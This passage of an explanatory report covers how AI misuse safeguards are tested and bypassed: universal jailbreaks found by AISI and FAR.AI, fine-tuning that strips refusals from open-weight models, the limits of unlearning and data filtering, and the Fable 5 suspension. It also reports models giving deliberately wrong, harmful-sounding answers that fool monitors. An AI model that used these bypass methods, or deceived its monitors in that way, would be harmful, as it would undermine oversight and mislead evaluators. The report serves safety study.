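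The calculation also helps interpret Anthropic's results. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in every million. If only 10 in a million were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 would be false alarms. The number of harmful requests is hard to establish because a company mostly learns about the ones its own systems flag.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do compared with missed requests. A student whose question about vaccines is blocked loses only a little time, especially if a weaker model answers it instead, while a missed request might contribute to an epidemic. A developer can therefore reasonably accept far more false alarms for biological weapons than for minor offences. False alarms do more harm in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions and defenders need the answers to do their jobs.

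### What expert attackers have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, employs specialists who try to break companies' safeguards and report what they find. In 2026 it developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

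AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release, and OpenAI strengthened the system in response to the findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as searching for vulnerabilities, and they appeared not to reduce its performance on public cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

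Ordinary attackers might not be able to do this in hours. AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the safety reasoner's working, and it saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately. An ordinary user may learn only that a request failed. In earlier joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, which is useful when a launch is weeks away, but it makes AISI's time a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. An outsider may also have months to try and needs to succeed only once.

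OpenAI gave four private testing organisations similar access for more than a month, and says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by specialised processors) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when blocking was switched off. It solved 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI made further changes.

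That last result confirms only that OpenAI's repair worked against a single attack it already knew about. AISI's testing is better evidence about attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen, and the safeguards failed in every round of that testing.

### The same attacks on every model

AISI's results are hard to compare between companies because its testers adapt to each system and their access varies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same fixed set of attacks on each company's model. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security.

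The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The requests covered biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear threats. To save money, the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more. Attacks that again worked at least half the time were tried on the full set of 72, and those that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

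| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert design | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |

Many of the attacks share techniques, so the totals of 448 and 249 overstate the number of separate weaknesses. The cost estimate allows for this by discounting near-duplicates. It multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed for each attack and the number of attacks an attacker would have to try. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than as a real price. The estimates for the most and least robust models differ by more than a hundredfold.

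Expert design raised the counts roughly tenfold but did not change where the weaknesses were. Across the five domains in Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. An unskilled attacker with the right software could therefore find many of the same weak points.

A company can also strengthen a model's defenses in one domain without improving them in others. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

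The zero for biology may reflect grading errors. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed that it was. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology, so even an attack that nearly always worked might fall short of the 75% mark. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes, so the totals are more likely too low than too high. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were scientifically correct.

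They used these attacks to define the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under its first version, no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds should reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Developers can meet the standard with defences that other companies have already described and deployed, so a model that fails it lacks protection its developer could have provided. Other attacks may still work on a model that passes.

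### What "none found" means

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, and FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest evidence that both results can be right comes from GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for it, even though AISI had developed one for cybersecurity in six hours.

Most of the difference probably comes from whether the attackers could adapt. FAR.AI deliberately left out methods that change an attack in response to the target's replies. Its expert wrote 500 attacks in advance for all the models and did not refine them for individual models. AISI's testers could use each failure to improve the next attempt, and they could often see which filter had caught them and why. A filter that catches every attack on a fixed list may still miss a small variation developed to get past it.

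FAR.AI also tested later than AISI. Its results date from the week of July 13th, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported. This may explain part of the difference, although AISI expected that similar jailbreaks would still work.

Even among fixed attacks, FAR.AI tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million combinations its techniques allow. If 0.3% of those combinations (about 300,000) worked on a model, 1,000 random tries would still all fail about 5% of the time. The random search can therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 0.3%. The expert attacks make 300,000 working combinations less likely, but they can't rule them out.

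"None found" therefore means that none of these 1,500 attacks worked reliably on that version of the model. This is still useful to know, because the same attacks broke Grok and Gemini hundreds of times. Someone who copies techniques from the internet will probably have much more trouble with Sol or Fable 5. But the result is weak evidence of how either would hold up against a skilled team that studies one system and keeps trying.

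### How the effort has changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems have become much harder to break. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's expert needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

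Biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, so the improvement may not extend to others. Davies also described a model that took 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI spent 6 hours on GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, but that figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the domain was different and the attackers had gained experience.

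Davies found that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance across the models AISI tested (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the differences to the effort and resources companies put into their defences, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving their layered safeguards for about a year by the time of the test.

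Attackers improve as well. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure, because a less skilled attacker could pay for computing time instead.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks. The company had mainly strengthened the filters for GPT-5.6, and says it put more work into the model's own resistance for Astra. None of the posts listed on AISI's blog is about a test of Astra's safeguards against misuse, or of those around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AISI has published a study of Astra in simulated cyberattacks, but it covers unauthorised actions the model took on its own initiative.

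## Open weights and fine-tuning: when refusals can be removed

The filters around GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 work because OpenAI and Anthropic run those models on their own servers, where every request has to pass through the filters. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

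A developer can publish a content filter along with the parameters, but users can run the model without it. The developer also can't monitor conversations, ban an account or recall a copy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

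A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, because they are part of its parameters, but the user can change those parameters by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material and needs only a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the refusals from 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these had received extra training meant to make their refusals harder to remove. An automated grader gave each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, based on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The researchers counted only alterations that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

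Within that limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 once altered. Larger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller trial, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

These results are more informative because the researchers limited how much general ability a model could lose. Without that limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%, and a model that answers every request but is usually wrong is not much use to an attacker. The study shows that refusals can disappear while general ability remains, but the grader did not check whether the advice was correct, so the quality of the harmful answers is unknown.

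Refusals can also disappear by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless material made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of capability. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own customers could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with safeguards deliberately disabled. Once someone publishes such a version, using it takes no more skill than using the original.

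Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a service. The customer supplies the examples, but the company does the training and keeps the parameters. The company can inspect the examples, add safety training, and continue to use its filters with the finished model. Researchers have nevertheless got harmful training past such inspections, and reliably detecting disguised examples remains unsolved.

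Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can do anything that a person with a downloaded model can do. The consequences could be worse than those of an open release, because a developer can decide not to publish a model that would be too dangerous without refusals. A closed model may be much more capable, and the company may consider it acceptable to offer only because of the filters around it.

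### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) measured how much more help a model gives with dangerous tasks once its refusals are removed. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards.

The direct way to measure this would be to ask dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. They instead multiplied two simpler measures:

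effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that Epifantsev and colleagues also used. The team took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, that the model answered.

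The tests covered five Llama-3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%.

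Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 4% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. Effective dangerous capability then rises from 0.02 to 0.52 in the smallest model, a gap of about 0.50, and from 0.03 to 0.81 in the largest, a gap of about 0.77. In both model families, the gap grew with model size.

The released models' effective dangerous capability showed almost no trend as the models grew. It stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size, and the exception was one 70-billion-parameter Llama that refused less often than the others. A tester who looked only at the released versions would have concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was about as dangerous as one with 1 billion.

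The measure probably makes the small models look more capable than they are. A model that knew nothing but guessed on every question would still score 0.25, because each question has four options. Some WMDP questions are also easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, not far below the smallest Llama's 55%. The usual correction for guessing, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, turns 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%. The larger model's corrected score is then twice the smaller one's, and corrected scores rise faster with model size than the published ones.

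Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as it is on harmless multiple-choice questions. It may be less accurate, in which case the combined measure overstates the danger. Fine-tuning to remove refusals also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and another way of removing refusals caused almost none. On the other hand, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the team's summary of the work, warns that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. The result also comes from only two model families, both now well behind the leading open-weight models.

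### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

FAR.AI tested models that were already public. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss to help decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

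In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, they first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve problems from hacking competitions.

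They compared the biology version with three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For cybersecurity they compared only with o3, using the ordinary version because it refused less than 1% of those tasks.

One of the biology tests asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned version scored higher. OpenAI attributes the improvement in biology partly to the removal of refusals and partly to greater capability, including better use of the browser. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

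On the biology tests OpenAI ran itself, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these four, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

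Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and gpt-oss had already received extensive training in these skills.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The evidence for the comparison with other open models is fairly strong, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The evidence that no attacker could reach High is weaker. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge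 that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that further training on biology texts might have brought out more capability.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of comparing each release with existing models. If ten releases in a row each improve on the last by 3 points, each advance looks small, but together they add 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that no open release may cross, however little it improves on existing models.

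### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing a model that lacks the dangerous capability, or one in which that capability is very hard to restore. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the parameters.

Researchers usually test either method by fine-tuning the model to undo it and counting the steps until the unwanted behaviour returns. A step is one update to the model's parameters, made after processing a small batch of examples. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the defences, even the best last only several hundred steps, and many last only dozens.

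The results depend so heavily on the attack that a defence can look excellent in its developers' own tests. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, and it cut Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. They tuned two defences in this way, and against a full-strength attack, every version of both left the tested models with scores of at least 0.82.

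They also applied seven published defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Another version of TAR, one of the seven defences, reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 in a published model that used it. But even before any attack, that model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A defence that reduces general ability this much would make an open model much less useful to people who aren't attacking it.

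### Filtering the training data

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both start with a model that already has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

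A list of keywords flagged documents as suspicious. In the strictest version, the team discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For another version, the team ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on WMDP's biology questions. When the team removed the answer options to make guessing harder, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

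To test durability, the team fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. The team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when a dangerous subject comes up, but fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid this defence.

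Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a short attack can usually run a longer one for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material might be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to build, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for actual hazardous material. Nobody has established how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

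Sam and colleagues found that their models were least safe when trained only on safe text, but they measured whether a model went along with harmful requests, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it knew particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as helping with harmful requests. A model that lacks the relevant biology knowledge may comply with a harmful request without being able to give useful help.

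Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without those reductions. After removing refusals from both models, they found no clear difference in biology. The models may have differed in other ways, but a model trained on half of the material may well learn most of what the full set contains.

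### Giving the model the missing information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no model, even with both defences, resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

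How much this matters depends on what the attacker still needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the uplift may be small. Their questions were also easy to answer for anyone who had the summary. But someone whose virus experiment keeps failing may not know which paper to look for, and the answer may require combining several papers with practical knowledge that isn't in any of them.

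A model that can search the web might find those papers itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than beginners, so a model that lacks knowledge of biology might also search badly, but they knew of no test of this in large models. They also say that no defence yet both stops a model from using supplied information and survives fine-tuning.

### Newer work on filtering

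*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines a more precise method that removes individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026), a later paper on tamper resistance, reports that this method preserves more useful knowledge for the same amount of suppression, but is less effective when filtering starts late in training.

Token-level filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the best open-weight models are far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. However, the experiments only went up to about 7 billion parameters, and the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. The paper recommends using other safeguards as well.

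*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions what the durability tests measure. If a developer removes a whole collection of harmful documents, the finished parameters contain no information about that collection (the mutual information between them is zero). But the model may have learned related things from safe texts, and zero mutual information does not determine how quickly it would learn the rest.

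How quickly a model relearns also depends on how its parameters represent its behavior. Models multiply many of their parameters together. If two numbers have to multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4, or 30 and 0.4, and the model would behave identically. But further training would affect the two pairs differently. Adding 0.1 to the second number changes the product to 12.3 in one case and 15 in the other.

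The researchers rewrote the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model along these lines, without changing its behaviour or removing any data. When fine-tuned, it then recovered the biology knowledge more slowly than the strictly filtered model did. Filtering still reduced what the models knew before fine-tuning. But slow recovery in one test does not prove that knowledge is missing, and a different attack might restore it faster.

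### Refusal tests of open releases

A refusal test of an open-weight model measures only how the developer's published version behaves. Attackers can remove the refusals or download a copy with them already removed, so the test cannot establish an upper limit on what the model would do for them.

Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on tests of the published version. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek's disclosures up to mid-2025 and found no sign that any of them had tested its models with refusals removed. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

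A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, when it also has search tools and relevant documents. The developer also needs a safety margin for attacks that nobody has developed yet, because it can't withdraw downloaded copies when better attacks appear.

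## What a successful bypass gives an attacker

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave most of its ability intact. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, not the model's parameters. The model may have to decipher a disguised request or keep up an artificial writing style while also solving a technical problem, such as why a virus won't grow. An attacker who gets past the refusals and filters may therefore get a worse answer than the model would have given to an innocent question of the same difficulty.

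### Compliant answers and correct answers

Early jailbreak studies mostly counted how often a model failed to refuse. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, instead graded how specific and convincing the answers were. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) summarises the resulting finding that many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than the model's replies to ordinary prompts. It also cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that many jailbroken answers were invented and posed no real threat.

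A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Checking it requires a question with a known answer, and measuring how much the jailbreak reduced accuracy also requires a version of the model that answers without one. Researchers rarely have either for dangerous subjects. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoided this problem by using models that had been made to refuse harmless, easily checked questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology. The researchers jailbroke these models and compared their answers with those the same models gave before they were made to refuse.

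The "jailbreak tax" is the relative loss:

tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

If a model gets 80% of questions right when nothing stops it and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. The team tried eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters, and found widespread evidence of a tax. Some of the questions came from the biology part of WMDP. A model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about a quarter of these right by guessing, so a fall from 80% to 25% would be a tax of only 69% even though the model had no useful knowledge left.

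Refusals that researchers add for an experiment may not behave like those a company trains into a product, so the tax on harmful questions could differ in size. To measure the tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity, the researchers asked developers for access to versions of their models without refusals.

Lost accuracy can set an attacker back more than a refusal. An attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may discover a wrong answer about a virus only after weeks in the laboratory. Suppose a model without refusals would answer 80% of questions correctly. One jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time but halves the accuracy to 40%. Another gets an answer only 40% of the time, with no loss of accuracy. On a single attempt, the first gives a correct answer 36% of the time and the second 32%. If the attacker can make three independent attempts and stops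 at the first answer, the first jailbreak gives a correct one about 40% of the time and the second about 63%. A test that measured only how often each jailbreak gets an answer would make the first look more than twice as dangerous.

Jailbreaks now seem to reduce the capabilities of the best models much less than those of weaker ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the loss shrinks substantially as models become more capable, and that one attack, abbreviated BPJ, caused a negligible loss. Some of the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared not to reduce the model's scores on public cybersecurity tests.

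Stronger models probably lose less capability when jailbroken because they have less trouble with awkward prompts. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that more capable models would understand more kinds of unusual input, and a model that reads a disguised request easily has more of its ability left for the problem. Whatever the cause, the loss is smallest in the models that could do the most harm. The average loss over many attacks is also the wrong figure for judging a determined attacker, who will use whichever jailbreak reduces capability least. The results for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore offer little reassurance about the models of 2026.

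### Answers that only sound harmful

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes models that met harmful requests with answers that sounded harmful but were subtly incorrect or otherwise useless in practice, even when they had other options, such as refusing. These wrong answers were not a side effect of a jailbreak. The researchers found no apparent cause for the behaviour, which varied unpredictably even within one family of models. More capable models were better at it.

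These answers fooled every text-only monitor the researchers tested. A safety test that relies on such a monitor will record a successful jailbreak when the attacker has received nothing useful, so it will overstate the harm the jailbreak could do. The monitor could also mislead attack developers, who may keep refining a method that produces convincing nonsense. The researchers compare the effect to a honeypot, a decoy that security teams use to occupy intruders.

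Linear probes on the models' internal activations reliably detected the false answers. The team tested the probes on questions with verifiable answers and used the probe directions to steer the models' behaviour. Steering should have had little effect if the probes were only picking up a coincidental pattern.

A jailbroken model may score badly because the prompt made the task harder or because the model gave a false answer when it could have given a correct one. In the second case, the model still has the ability, and a different bypass might bring it out. Relying on such false answers as a safeguard would be unwise, because nobody designed the behaviour or can predict which models will show it. The behaviour could also harm honest users. A vaccine researcher whose question resembles a dangerous request would know to look elsewhere after a refusal, but could act on a false answer.

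### Long operations and narrow jailbreaks

Even a correct answer is seldom enough for an attacker to cause severe harm. OpenAI argues that such harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed barriers at many points so that someone who completes one step should still fail later. It also expects narrow jailbreaks to take a lot of effort over the many exchanges of a serious cyberattack.

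How much unreliable jailbreaks hinder an attacker depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an operation includes 20 steps that the safeguards would normally block, and the attacker has a different jailbreak for each one, and each jailbreak works half the time. If a single failure ended the operation, the chance of finishing would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But an attacker whose prompt fails can usually send another. With unlimited retries, the attacker is certain to finish eventually, after 40 attempts on average.

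Account bans change the result again. If every failed attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, the chance of getting through one step before a ban is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

and the chance of getting through all 20 on one account is 0.91^20, or about 15%. The argument is therefore mostly about monitoring. A long chain exposes the attacker to detection many times, but it offers much less protection if the company seldom acts on what it detects or the attacker can easily open new accounts.

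An attacker also needs fewer jailbreaks than exchanges with the model. Much of a cyberattack is ordinary programming that no filter would block, and an attacker can give some of the rest to an open-weight model. A model that works as an agent may carry out many steps after one prompt. A universal jailbreak, like those the AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6, removes the need for a separate jailbreak for each request.

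Attackers also differ in how many steps of an attack they need help with. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), but could not on their own carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. The people most able to misuse these models are therefore those who can do the rest themselves. An expert may need only one or two blocked answers, which a narrow jailbreak could supply. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for a beginner who depends on the model throughout the attack.

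### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a single narrow jailbreak made one of the world's most capable models unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9th. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards around Fable 5 kept the public from using that ability.

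Anthropic had prepared for attempts to get past its safeguards. It says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It also says the US government, the AI Security Institute, private testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the launch, but that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

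Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that the researchers had presented a security exercise as ordinary code repair.

After learning of the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12th to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

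In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

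Anthropic then tested other models more systematically and reported on June 30th that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

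If those results are right, the Amazon researchers' outputs gave an attacker almost nothing new. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so nobody could have withdrawn it. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and it does not say in its account how many attempts the other models had or how much guidance they had on where to look. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a passage somebody has already picked out.

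The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got from the model. It doesn't show whether the same technique could have made the model reveal a vulnerability that no weaker model can find. Testers could check this by trying the technique on programs known to contain such flaws, but Anthropic's account describes no such test.

### The government's side

Much less is public about why the Commerce Department considered the bypass dangerous. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30th after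 reviewing the national security concerns, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic said in its announcement that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement would be important independent support, but this account of it comes from Anthropic.

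Techzine judged the bypass minor at most and the government's response excessive, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. It also mentioned a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If officials believed that, they may have thought any way around Fable 5's safeguards could give an attacker everything the underlying model could do. Anthropic looked at what this particular bypass had produced. This is only a guess about the government's thinking, but it would explain why the two sides disagreed so sharply about how serious the bypass was after looking at the same report.

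### The new classifier and the safety margin

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26th, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1st. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies to one known technique, so it is little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

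The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Users had already complained about over-blocking at the first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic has not given a false-positive rate for the change, so outsiders can't judge how much legitimate work it disrupts.

In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories.

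| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
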